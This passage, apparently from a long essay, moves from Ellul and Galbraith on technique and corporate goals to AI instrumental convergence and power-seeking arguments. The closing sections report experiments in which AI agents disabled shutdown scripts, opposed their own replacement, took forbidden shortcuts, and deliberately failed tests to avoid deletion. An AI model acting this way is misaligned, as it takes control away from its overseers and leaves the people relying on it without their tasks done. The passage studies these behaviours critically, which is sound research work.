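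A bigger connection would have helped, but it's hard to say how much. Neighboring states were short of power too, but their operators made much smaller cuts, partly because they could import a great deal of electricity from further east. El Paso, in the far west of Texas, belongs to the Western grid and had hardly any blackouts. But its utility had also paid to protect its equipment after a freeze in 2011, so its connections to other states don't fully explain why it had so few.

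Ellul's argument depends on separation doing enough harm to force people to join. In Texas that harm became enormous and public, but lawmakers kept the grid separate and ordered power companies to prepare for cold weather. Texans had been able to choose a less efficient arrangement for political reasons since 1935, and their leaders chose it again after the disaster.

Texas is only a partial exception, though, because utilities within the state joined into one grid, as Ellul expected. Texas refused federal control but accepted a good deal of central control from the state government. A single operator, overseen by a state commission, runs the grid, which carries about 90 percent of the electricity Texans use.

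### Efficient for what purpose

The Texas case also shows a problem with the idea of a single most efficient method. A power station without frost protection costs less than a protected one in a mild winter, but far more in a winter like 2021. Before engineers can say which station is more efficient, somebody has to decide how much a rare disaster should count.

Truth and Power's *Jacques Ellul on politics in the age of advanced technology* illustrates the objection with cathedrals. To a medieval Christian, a cathedral was useful, and craftsmen and prayer were the most efficient way to build one. Things are useful only for some purpose, and technology may not determine that purpose.

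Electricity markets show how much depends on this. In many of them, the operator ranks power stations by price and runs the cheapest first until supply meets demand. This is very close to Ellul's picture of a person who only records which method did best. Suppose a coal plant can produce a megawatt-hour for £35 and a gas plant for £45. The coal plant runs first. But it emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, while the gas plant emits about 0.4. The difference is half a tonne, so if the government charges more than £20 for each tonne emitted, the gas plant runs first, even though neither plant has changed.

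Britain did something like this when it introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013 and raised it steeply over the next two years. Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40 percent in 2012 to about 2 percent in 2019. Pollution rules and the growth of wind power also contributed, but the carbon price, which Parliament had decided to impose, was an important cause. It made coal plants more expensive to run, so the operators, who still chose the cheapest plant, used them less.

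Ellul expected experts to turn the choice of goals into one more technical problem, through what he called a "technical inquiry into ends". They would measure human needs and leave out anything they could not express mathematically. Economists have since tried to calculate the right carbon price by adding up the damage that a ton of carbon dioxide will do. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put that damage at about $190 a ton.

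However, the agency also published figures of $120 and $340, which came from the same models and differed only in the discount rate, which sets how much less a loss counts the further in the future it is. Economists can look to interest rates for guidance, but using them to settle what we owe our great-grandchildren is itself a moral choice. The calculation still involved a choice of goal, but made that choice harder to notice for someone in a control room who sees only a ranked list of power stations.

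The same thing happens with software. Elwell offers social media algorithms as an example of technique that runs by itself. They adjust to users' behavior to maximize clicks or time spent, and often favor extreme content as a result. But the companies chose those targets and can replace them. In 2018, Facebook began to favor posts that friends would comment on and share, to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions". In internal documents that became public in 2021, its own researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage. Facebook had picked a better goal but lost much of it by reducing it to a count of comments and shares. This supports Ellul's worry about measuring ends, but not his claim that nobody chooses them.

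### What would count against Ellul

Ellul's concept of technique is so broad that it can explain almost any outcome. France applied technique when it nationalized its electricity industry, and so did Britain when it privatized its own in the name of efficiency. If Texas keeps its grid separate, politics is slowing technique down for now. Ellul allowed for such obstacles, and Elwell notes that Ellul was always imprecise about when his forecasts would come true but certain about the direction. This lets his defenders treat any failed forecast as delayed.

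The best defense of a theory this broad is that it can still be useful if it yields narrower claims that could turn out to be wrong. Natural selection applies to all living things, and biologists test it with predictions about particular species. Ellul made such claims about electricity, and some of them failed. He also claimed that technical progress is irreversible. Yet Congress stopped an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Germany shut its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023, although they still worked. A defender could say that Germany only exchanged one technique for another, but then it's hard to see what would count as a reversal.

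The same difficulty affects what Ellul's readers now write about AI. Academics have long accused Ellul of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Elwell finds support for Ellul in technicians' repeated claims that nobody can stop or even slow the development of general AI, despite its dangers. But these claims show what technicians believe, and the belief may help make itself true. A company has little reason to stop if it expects its rivals to carry on regardless. People would then face a problem of cooperation, as Europe's grid operators do, which is difficult but not hopeless.

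Elwell also admits that Ellul said too little about who pays for new technology. The American military funded one of the first electronic computers because it needed artillery calculations, and later funded the network that grew into the internet. In his preface, Elwell expects AI to increase the power of large organizations because they are best placed to use it. This prediction is more specific than the claim that technique is autonomous, and we can check it by seeing who gains from AI.

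Ellul's forecast about computers was better than that of Mumford, who thought they could only follow programs. Ellul expected "electronic brains" to do many kinds of intellectual work better than people, and he thought organizations would want to limit the human part in production because people get tired, make mistakes and go on strike. His account of management also suggests that if a manager only records which method won, a company can give the job to software. Somebody would still have to choose what the software measures, as Parliament did when it put a price on carbon.

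## Galbraith's large corporation and the specialists who run it

Ellul's manager adopts the most efficient method because a competitor would otherwise take the business. John Kenneth Galbraith thought the largest companies had mostly escaped that pressure. They were big enough to set their own prices and influence what customers bought, so the people who ran them had some choice of goals. He wanted to know who those people were and which goals they chose.

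Galbraith was a Harvard economist who had run American price controls during the Second World War and served as President Kennedy's ambassador to India. *The New Industrial State* (Galbraith, 1967) describes an economy in which a few hundred corporations produce much of the output. The book was a best seller, and he revised it three times, last in 1985. By his later figures, the 200 largest manufacturers owned two-thirds of the assets used in American manufacturing in 1974.

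### From the first Ford to the Mustang

Galbraith's argument starts with the time it takes to make something complicated. Henry Ford and his partners set up the Ford Motor Company in June 1903 and had a car on the market that October, with about 125 employees. They could get ordinary steel from a warehouse in the morning and shape it that afternoon. The machine shop that made their engines could have switched to steam engines within hours. When customers complained that the brakes didn't work, and a dealer in Los Angeles reported that the front wheels turned the wrong way, the company quickly fixed the faults.

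Ford launched the Mustang in the spring of 1964, after three and a half years of preparation. Its managers settled the design in late 1962, so they were committed to that car for about eighteen months before they sold any. They spent $9 million on engineering and styling and $50 million on tooling. This time, a mistake like front wheels that turned the wrong way would have been extremely expensive.

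Galbraith thought technology produced these delays because people can apply expert knowledge only to small parts of a task. A metallurgist can't apply what he knows to a whole car, only to parts of it, such as the metal in the engine block. So a company divides the work among specialists and hires more specialists to fit the pieces together. Long before it earns any money from the car, it spends money on tools that are useless for making anything else. Its staff therefore have to know years ahead roughly what steel and labor will cost and how many people will want the car. To make sure of these things, they sign long contracts, buy up suppliers and advertise, which Galbraith called planning.

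The Mustang fits this account less neatly than Galbraith suggested. He wrote that its parts and tools could serve only that car, but Ford took much of the chassis and many engine parts from the Falcon, a compact car it already made. Ford also badly underestimated demand for the Mustang. A few years earlier, it had planned the Edsel at least as carefully, and few people wanted it. Galbraith called the Edsel an exception and correctly predicted that critics would bring it up.

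Galbraith himself described another failure. The aircraft division of General Dynamics lost $425 million on jet airliners around 1960, partly because the orders it had counted on never came. The company survived because it also sold submarines, missiles and telephones. Galbraith took this to show that a large company can survive whatever losses its planning fails to prevent. That is plausible, but it is different from claiming that big companies control their markets.

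### Who makes the decisions

Galbraith argued that when a decision needs the knowledge of many people, those people make it. He illustrated this with an imaginary toaster that burns a message, such as a monogram or a prayer, onto the toast. Somebody fairly junior in product development at General Electric has the idea. Engineers work out whether a toaster can do lettering and what it would cost, and market researchers estimate how many people would buy one. If the engineers say it can't be done, the president of the company won't overrule them, because he doesn't know enough to. If everyone is in favor, he is unlikely to refuse, because people remember a missed opportunity.

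A superior can question a single expert and reverse that expert's decision. But a superior who wants to reverse a group's decision safely needs another group that knows as much, so the power stays with specialists. Galbraith had learned this in wartime Washington, where he was formally responsible for almost every price in the United States. Lawyers, accountants and people who knew the industry had worked on each decision before it reached him. Checking one properly would have taken hours or days, and a dozen more would have gone through in the meantime.

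Galbraith found the same thing in the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves commanded it, while the physicist Enrico Fermi rode a bicycle to work at Los Alamos. He thought that Fermi and a few colleagues could have ended the project in its early stages, but that the army could have replaced Groves at any moment. Mumford described almost the reverse, a machine whose parts are interchangeable except for the man at the top.

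Galbraith used the term "technostructure" for everyone who contributes specialized knowledge, talent or experience to group decisions. It includes everyone from the chief executive down to, but not including, the clerks and factory workers who follow instructions. His "mature corporation" is a large firm in which power has passed from an owner to the technostructure.

Galbraith argued that power goes to whoever supplies what is hardest to obtain or replace. This was once land, and later capital. By the 1960s large companies could usually find capital, but a working team of specialists was difficult to put together. In *Marxism for moderns*, the economist Harry Johnson (1967) remarked that Galbraith, unlike the Marxists of the day, understood Marx's method of analyzing society.

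Berle and Means had already explained how scattered shareholders lose their power. Galbraith added that shareholders and bankers can't judge technical decisions, and that a profitable company doesn't need their money. It can pay for new factories out of its own earnings, so no outsider can attach conditions to the money.

Corporations still treat shareholders as if they were in charge. In 1956, more than 100,000 shareholders of Bethlehem Steel sent their votes to a committee of managers, which used them to elect a board made up entirely of managers. At a hearing the next year, Senator Estes Kefauver observed that the directors had paid themselves about $6.5 million. The company's president objected to that wording but accepted "approved by the stockholders". IBM's house magazine paid Galbraith for his chapter on this subject but never printed it. The editors felt it would be bad manners to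 tell IBM's shareholders that they had no power, though they didn't dispute what he wrote.

Galbraith's claim that owners have lost power is much better supported than his claim that chief executives have. The economist Robert Heilbroner, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in June 1967, agreed that experts were gaining power but thought Galbraith had described a trend as though it were complete. He thought specialists propose, and the directors or a few top officers decide. The Marxist political theorist Ralph Miliband was blunter in *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism* (1968), writing that experts work out how best to carry out a policy that other people have chosen, and that Galbraith had no concrete evidence to the contrary.

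The toaster example shows that specialists can stop an idea that won't work. But companies often have several ideas that would work and can't afford them all. If the engineers approve both the toaster and a new iron, no technical finding settles which one General Electric should make. Galbraith also accepted that leaders choose who sits on the committees, and called this perhaps their most important function. Choosing the members gives leaders a good deal of influence over what the committees decide.

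Galbraith's own example, the Ford Motor Company, weakens his argument. The Ford family held 40 percent of the votes, and Galbraith wrote that members of such families had earned their influence by belonging to the technostructure. But in 1978 Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, dismissed the company's president, Lee Iacocca, who had championed the Mustang. Iacocca belonged to the technostructure too, and it's hard to see his dismissal as the decision of a group of specialists.

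### What the specialists want

Galbraith thought it absurd to assume, as economists usually did, that mature corporations try to make as much profit as possible. Economists usually based this assumption on people's selfishness, but the profits go to shareholders whom the managers have never met. Companies also forbid their employees to make money from inside knowledge. Economists therefore had to believe that managers would accept limits on their own gains while making as much money as possible for strangers.

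He started instead from survival, which he considered the first goal of any organization. For the technostructure, surviving means continuing to make its own decisions. It can do so as long as the company earns enough to pay the usual dividend and finance its own investment. If earnings fall below that level, the company has to borrow, and lenders start asking questions. Shareholders may also revolt or sell to somebody who wants to take over the company. Above that level, more profit adds very little to the managers' independence, and most of the extra money goes to other people.

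This gives managers a reason to avoid risks that shareholders would like them to take. Suppose they can choose between a project that is sure to earn $50 million and one that has an even chance of earning $150 million or losing $10 million. The second would earn $70 million on average, and a shareholder with money in many companies would probably prefer it. Managers who could lose their independence after a bad year would choose the sure $50 million.

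Large companies did rarely lose money. In all but two of the years from 1954 to 1976, fewer than five of the top hundred American industrial companies made a loss. Even in the severe recession of 1974 and 1975, only four did in the first year and three in the second. But we can't infer the managers' aims from these figures, because a big company that tried to maximize profit would rarely lose money either.

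Galbraith thought that once earnings are safe, members of the technostructure want sales to grow as fast as possible. Growth creates senior posts, and the people who brought it about are the obvious candidates for them. It also protects against shrinking, which is particularly painful for specialists. A company can lay off factory workers and call them back later, but it can't easily put a research team back together. The people deciding on the cuts would also have to dismiss their own colleagues. Managers therefore sometimes take low-profit work "to hold the organization together".

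Two further goals are technical achievement and a rising dividend, but only if they don't endanger safe earnings or growth. Goals such as supporting education or improving the town rank lower. AI theorists also expect many artificial agents to pursue goals like survival, independence and growth, although Galbraith derived his list from the careers of salaried staff.

### Selling more for less profit

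The economist William Baumol had published a theory in 1959 in which firms try to maximize sales while keeping profit above a minimum. A small example shows how such a company would behave. Suppose it can sell Q machines a week at a price of 100 − Q dollars, so that it sells 30 at $70 each or 40 at $60. Each machine costs $40 to make, and the company also pays $300 a week in rent. Its weekly profit is its revenue minus its costs:

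Q × (100 − Q) − (40Q + 300) = 60Q − Q² − 300

This is highest when Q is 30. Selling one more machine would mean lowering the price of all the others, and the extra revenue wouldn't cover the $40 it costs to make.

Now suppose the managers want as much revenue as possible but need a profit of at least $500 to keep shareholders quiet. Profit is exactly $500 at 20 machines and at 40. The managers choose 40 because it brings in more revenue.

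| What the managers want | Machines sold | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest profit | 30 | $70 | $2,100 | $600 |
| The highest revenue, with a profit of at least $500 | 40 | $60 | $2,400 | $500 |
| The highest revenue, with no minimum profit | 50 | $50 | $2,500 | $200 |

In the second row, the managers give up a sixth of the first row's profit and raise revenue by a seventh. The shareholders lose $100 a week, but every customer pays $10 less. A company can therefore serve its customers better because it has escaped its owners' control.

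We can also tell the two kinds of company apart by raising the rent by $75. The managers who want the highest profit change nothing, because selling 30 machines at $70 each still earns the most profit. The managers who want revenue would now fall short of the $500 profit they need, so they have to cut production to 35 machines and raise the price to $65.

Galbraith thought he had seen something like this in practice. Big companies usually raised their prices after agreeing to higher wages. He reasoned that a higher price would also have brought in more money before the wage increase, so the company must have been holding back. But the managers who want the highest profit would also raise the price after a wage increase, even though they weren't holding anything back. Suppose higher wages raise the cost of each machine from $40 to $44. Those managers now do best by selling 28 machines at $72.

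The example covers a single week, whereas Galbraith was writing about growth over many years. That matters because companies pay for growth largely out of profits, so managers who want to grow also want to make money. Heilbroner argued in his review that all of Galbraith's goals are compatible with making as much profit as possible in the long run. When another critic made this point, Galbraith replied that over any fixed period, managers seeking growth would set different prices and spend differently from managers seeking the most profit. He was right, but someone who can see only what a company does may not be able to tell which goal its managers have.

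### How staff and society come to share the goals

Thousands of employees with different interests have to work toward these goals. Galbraith explained why they do by asking why a man might dig a ditch for a group. Somebody may be threatening him with a club, or paying him. He may also come to think the group's goals are better than his own, which Galbraith called identification, a term he took from the organization theorist Herbert Simon. Or he may join hoping to get the ditch dug where he wants it, which Galbraith called adaptation. Some American officials gave this kind of reason for going along with the Vietnam War, saying they stayed to influence other things.

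Galbraith pictured the corporation as a set of rings. Shareholders, on the outside, care only about money and sell when they can get more elsewhere. Factory workers work mostly for pay but have some loyalty to the company. Identification and adaptation grow stronger toward the center, where people have, or believe they have, some say in what the company does. One executive vice president told an interviewer that he had lost two wives to his job and would probably make the same sacrifice again.

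Adaptation also works between the company and society. Engineers and managers like to think that their work does some good, which is easier if everyone agrees that more production is progress. Galbraith argued that they spread this belief mainly by taking it for granted. Each rise in the gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country produces, then counts as good news, even if part of the increase comes from harmful products such as cigarettes.

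This part of the theory is hard to test. Galbraith admitted that he couldn't say how much of society's enthusiasm for growth came from corporations. People also wanted growth because they had always been short of goods and because it reduced unemployment. Communist governments admired growth as much as American ones did. He could reply that large Soviet enterprises also had a technostructure, but then we would need a rich country without large organizations to test the theory.

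### The evidence up to 1980

Researchers could more easily test whether companies run by managers earn less than companies run by owners. In 1968, Joseph Monsen, John Chiu and David Cooley published a comparison of large American firms over the years 1952 to 1963. Galbraith reported in later editions of his book that the firms run by managers had earned a "substantially and consistently" lower return on the money invested in them.

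Galbraith would have predicted this, but it has other possible explanations. A family may hold on to its shares because the company is doing well. Firms whose managers just want a quiet life would also earn lower profits. Galbraith needed to show that the management-controlled firms grew faster in return, and he cited no such result. He also acknowledged that Robert Larner, whose figures he used to show how scattered shareholders had become, didn't believe that this had changed managers' incentives.

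Miliband argued that managers want much the same as owners because many of them are owners. The chairman of General Motors, Frederic Donner, held only 0.017 percent of its stock, but that stake was worth about $3.9 million. A decision that lowered the share price by 5 percent would have cost him nearly $200,000. Miliband also quoted a study in which 73 percent of 215 top executives had gained at least $50,000 from stock options during the 1950s. In about 150 of the 500 largest industrial companies, an individual or a family still held at least a tenth of the votes. Even managers who own no stock need profits, he added, because growth and every other goal cost money.

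Donner's shares do show that top managers had more reason to care about profit than Galbraith allowed. But for every $1,000 that General Motors' shareholders lost, Donner lost only 17 cents. He would still have preferred a bigger company to a more profitable one if running it was worth more to him than his share of the lost profit. His shares also matter much less if Galbraith was right that engineers and market researchers make the decisions than if Miliband and Heilbroner were right that the top officers do.

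The best-known attack came from Robert Solow of MIT, in the autumn 1967 issue of *The Public Interest*. According to *the sovereign and the sovereign consumer* (2012), Galbraith replied in the same issue, and the British economist Robin Marris then took his side. Solow answered both. In *The truth further refined*, Solow (1968) described himself as "politically biased in favor of Galbraith", so this wasn't a quarrel between left and right.

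As Galbraith told it later, Solow thought that companies still mostly maximized profit and that advertisements for rival firms, such as the car rental companies Hertz and Avis, cancel each other out. Galbraith retorted that in that case cigarette advertising would have no effect on smoking. This is a good argument that advertising changes what people want. But Galbraith's theory of planning also requires each company to control its own sales, and Solow's objection is stronger against that claim. Ford had to sell Mustangs, and an advertisement that made people want a car in general might have led them to buy a Chevrolet.

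Solow also defended economists for working on small, precise questions. Galbraith thought this kept them from noticing large mistakes, such as leaving power out of economics. Economists did tend to ignore the power of large corporations, but Galbraith's sweeping account gave them few predictions precise enough to check.

In *Searching for the New Industrial State*, Harold Demsetz (1974) summarized three sets of tests of some of Galbraith's claims. In the first, he took 70 companies and subtracted each one's average return on shareholders' money from its average sales growth between 1958 and 1970. He took a high figure as a sign that managers had given up profit for growth. If Galbraith was right, the figure should have been higher at companies that resembled his mature corporation, such as those that were very large or advertised heavily. None of the 24 comparisons supported Galbraith, although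 a few should have done so by chance. In some, large companies and heavy advertisers gave up less profit than others.

This test is weaker than it looks because it compares companies as if they all had the same opportunities. Suppose a powerful company could earn 20 percent while growing 6 percent a year, but its managers choose to earn 15 percent and grow 9. Demsetz's measure gives it a score of minus 6 (9 minus 15). An ordinary company that earns 10 percent and grows 6, without giving up any profit for growth, scores minus 4 (6 minus 10). By this measure, the ordinary company would appear to care more about growth. Demsetz also sorted companies by features such as size and advertising, not by whether managers or owners controlled them.

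In his second set of tests, he checked whether planning makes industries more stable. He compared 375 industries and found that employment varied more where a few firms dominated. Galbraith could have answered that these figures include factory workers, whom he expected companies to lay off. But if big companies could manage demand for their products, they would have had less need to lay anyone off.

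Demsetz had earlier tested defense contractors, which Galbraith thought had the most secure planning of all, with long contracts and the government as their customer. He looked at thirteen companies that got more than 30 percent of their sales from defense. From 1949 to 1964, their yearly returns to shareholders varied about 21 percent more than the returns on thirteen stocks picked at random. Volatile stocks don't prove that the engineers' jobs were insecure, but they are surprising for an industry that Galbraith had described as nearly riskless.

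Robert Heilbroner noted in The New York Review of Books in 1967, before Demsetz had tested any of Galbraith's work, that many economists had dismissed it. The free-market economist Milton Friedman lectured on Galbraith in Britain in late 1976, and the published version included the views of Demsetz, Solow and other critics. But none of the tests measured who makes the decisions inside a corporation, and the rest of Galbraith's theory depends on his claim about that.

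Galbraith revised several of his own views in his 1985 introduction. He admitted that he hadn't foreseen the wave of takeovers or the success of Japanese competitors, which made planning far less reliable. He had also thought too highly of the technostructure. He now believed that as companies age, they tend to promote people who resemble their current executives and to treat whatever they did in the past as wisdom. He had met such executives in the steel industry during the war and couldn't explain why he had left them out of the book. If he was right about them, companies run by managers may have earned less simply because many of those managers weren't very good.

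## Galbraith's corporate goals compared with the goals expected of AI systems

Galbraith inferred the goals of large corporations from what their salaried specialists want. Some forty years later, writers on AI drew up a similar list of goals for AI systems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He reasoned that, whatever its goal, a system will tend to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, because doing so helps it reach that goal. He called these tendencies drives and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted".

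Nick Bostrom gave this idea, instrumental convergence, its best-known form in 2012. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom argued that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, some of the same things would raise an agent's chances of success, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

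Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short explanation of why an AI system would try to survive: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot that compares plans for fetching coffee will pick one in which it stays on, because the plans in which somebody switches it off end without coffee. It will do this although nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

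### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals and asked how often an agent's best plan leads toward it.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two chairs and stay in whichever it prefers. It is rewarded only for where it ends up, and the three outcomes (off, first chair, second chair) have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In two of the six possible orders, being off has the highest reward, so the agent switches itself off. In the other four, it enters the room. With nine chairs, the agent would avoid shutdown in nine-tenths of the possible orders.

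Turner and colleagues proved this for a large class of environments. Suppose two choices lead to separate sets of futures, and the first set contains a copy of everything in the second. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favor the first choice as favor the second. A system that is switched off has only one future, so the best plan usually avoids being switched off.

The proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly and that its reward depends only on which of a finite number of situations it is in. "Usually" is based on counting the ways rewards can be shuffled among those situations, but developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

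In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) shows how much the conclusion depends on what one counts. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has eighteen places to count sheep and the room still has two chairs, the agent prefers Dreamland in nine-tenths of cases. By this reasoning, engineers might make an AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. That seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, however many there are. But then we can also infer little from the number of states about whether the agent would avoid being off.

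### The two lists compared

| Galbraith's corporation | Why its specialists want this | AI counterpart | Why an AI might pursue this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | They keep their positions and their power to decide | Self-preservation | It can't work toward its goal once it is off |
| Autonomy | Lenders and shareholders don't question their decisions | Freedom from interference | People who can restrict it may stop it from reaching its goal |
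| Growth in sales | Growth creates senior posts | Resource acquisition | Money, computers and materials help with most goals |
| Technical virtuosity | It brings technologists jobs and prestige | Self-improvement | A better planner gets closer to its goal |

The lists match best on autonomy. Galbraith noticed that outsiders couldn't understand why executives of very profitable companies were so afraid of regulation. He thought these executives were protecting their independence, which they valued more than profit. Poor earnings threaten that independence, partly because they bring in management consultants, who look into executives' pay and performance. An AI agent that hid its mistakes to avoid being retrained would be behaving much like these executives.

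The goals match less closely on growth. The managers in the earlier example who wanted as much revenue as possible sold 40 machines a week instead of 30 and earned $100 less profit. An agent gathering resources for later use would have sold 30 and kept the extra $100. Sales growth can bring the staff promotions even when it leaves the company with less to spend.

Technical virtuosity and self-improvement have little in common. By virtuosity Galbraith meant mostly new products, which are closer to the better technology on Bostrom's list, and he expected a company to drop a technical project that endangered its earnings, or to get the government to carry the risk. Self-improvement means a system redesigns its own reasoning. On Omohundro's website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes any irrationality in a system as an opportunity to improve. By 1985 Galbraith thought aging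 corporations did nearly the opposite, because their executives promoted people like themselves.

### Where the reasoning differs

Galbraith's argument depends on people having interests of their own. If engineers and managers didn't care about security and promotion, he would have no reason to expect corporations to pursue growth. The argument for instrumental convergence assumes only that an AI system has a final goal and can plan.

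The two theories therefore lead to different predictions when survival conflicts with the original goal. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips learns that it could make more of them by melting down its own computers than by running for another century. If the theory about AI is right, it will melt them down. A paperclip company's staff would lose their jobs if the company did the same, so Galbraith would expect them to find something else to sell. Public agencies have also changed their missions to stay open.

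Bostrom, by contrast, expects AI agents to protect their final goals. If someone changes a paperclip maximizer's goal to making staples, the world will probably end up with fewer paperclips, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality, which means taking effective means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to keep the ends it has.

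The theories also differ on whether a goal can be achieved well enough. Galbraith's technostructure avoids risks and cares much less about profit once its earnings are safe. In the standard AI argument, the system is a maximizer, so it has a reason to acquire more computers even if they would only raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

But not all maximizers want the same kind of power. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives an example in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that would be happy with nine of the ten outcomes should choose the first option and rule out the bad one, which makes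 it certain to be satisfied instead of about 92 percent likely. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent.

Galbraith's specialists resemble the agent that is easy to please. Most results suit them, and they mainly want to be able to prevent a disaster. A company they run is less alarming than a paperclip maximizer, but it would still resist anyone who threatened its independence.

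### What the critics dispute

Critics of instrumental convergence mostly accept that resources would be useful to an AI, but they question whether it would therefore pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might well fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

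To test the thesis more generally, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. He finds that Sia would tend to leave less to chance, protect her current desires and choose actions that give her more choices later, but he finds no general tendency toward survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. Because her desires are random and concern whole ways the world might go, she is as likely to prefer those in which she no longer exists as those in which she survives.

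This result depends heavily on what "random" means. Gallow assumes that knowing how much Sia likes one future tells us nothing about how much she likes another. But an agent that likes paperclips will like many similar futures that contain a lot of them, and in most of those futures something has to make the paperclips. In a reply to readers of a draft, Gallow agreed that this assumption was the one to object to, but asked which probabilities he should use instead. Nobody can answer that with much confidence until we know more about how AI systems come to have goals.

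Thorstad makes a similar distinction between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would seek power even if this meant permanently disempowering humanity. He doesn't think the power-seeking theorem comes close to showing this. Most random rearrangements of his own values would make him a criminal, but his upbringing didn't rearrange them at random.

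Thorstad's optimism about training is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give everyone tumors to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan, but not how it would act if it ran a laboratory. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann also warn that penalizing the power-seeking developers notice may teach a system to seek power where they aren't looking.

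Defenders of the thesis have replied to parts of this criticism. Tarsney proves that, on some natural definitions of power, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose more power than less. But he also proves that we often can't say which of two options offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. The thesis is most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because that would help with almost any goal. It may be of little use in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources.

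*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the dispute over random desires by deriving an AI's incentive to avoid human control without averaging over possible goals. But it concedes that an argument can't predict what an agent will do if it gives only the direction of an incentive and not its size. Experiments are still needed to measure the size of the incentive and how training changes it.

### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

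In 2025 the research group Palisade Research gave AI agents simple mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Some agents disabled the shutdown script. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setup and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. In Palisade's own tests, stronger instructions reduced sabotage by most models but didn't end it.

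DeepMind's researchers presented this as a more ordinary explanation than self-preservation. But an agent that stays on to finish its work is doing what the coffee robot does. The finding is reassuring mainly because a clear instruction was enough to change Gemini's behavior.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether 23 models judged an AI upgrade differently depending on their role in it. Each model saw the same test scores for an existing AI system and a slightly better replacement, and judged the upgrade once as each system. The researchers counted how often a model opposed the upgrade as the existing system but supported it as the replacement. Thirteen models did so more than 40 percent of the time, and the rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok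 4. As the existing system, models often brought up the costs of switching, which they dismissed when they were the replacement. Models were generally more consistent when they reasoned for longer before answering.

This is a familiar bias in people who review their own departments. But a model that argues for whichever side it is assigned would get the same score, so the test can't show whether a model tends to preserve itself or to play a role.

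Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested how ten models act in more ordinary circumstances. They gave the models office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited, such as taking another team's budget or tampering with a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number of runs with a shortcut rose from 4 in 210 to 37. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

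The most relevant result for instrumental convergence is that, when the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it much less often if it didn't help with the task. So they were partly responding to its usefulness, as the thesis predicts. But the experiment doesn't show that agents with very different final goals would all do the same things.

Agents went against what people wanted more often in another test of actions, *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which put 15 models through 142 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated person asks an agent to do something that would get it or a related agent shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The agents resisted in 26.4 percent of almost 7,000 runs, and in 70 percent of the runs where they resisted, what the person needed didn't happen. Resistance ranged from 4 percent of runs for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.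 Agents resisted most when they had to give up access or computing power, in 69 percent of runs. Among the kinds of request, shutdown ranked near the middle for resistance.

Some of these agents did seem to respond to what would happen to them. Resistance blocked the outcome in 24 percent of runs when the agents faced permanent deletion, and in 12 percent when they faced restriction instead. Agents deliberately failed a short test in 24 percent of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 percent when the score had no such effect.

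Some of what Zhang and colleagues count as self-preservation is concern for other people or a general reluctance to delete things. A coding agent that had to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary software tool as when it would remove the agents themselves.

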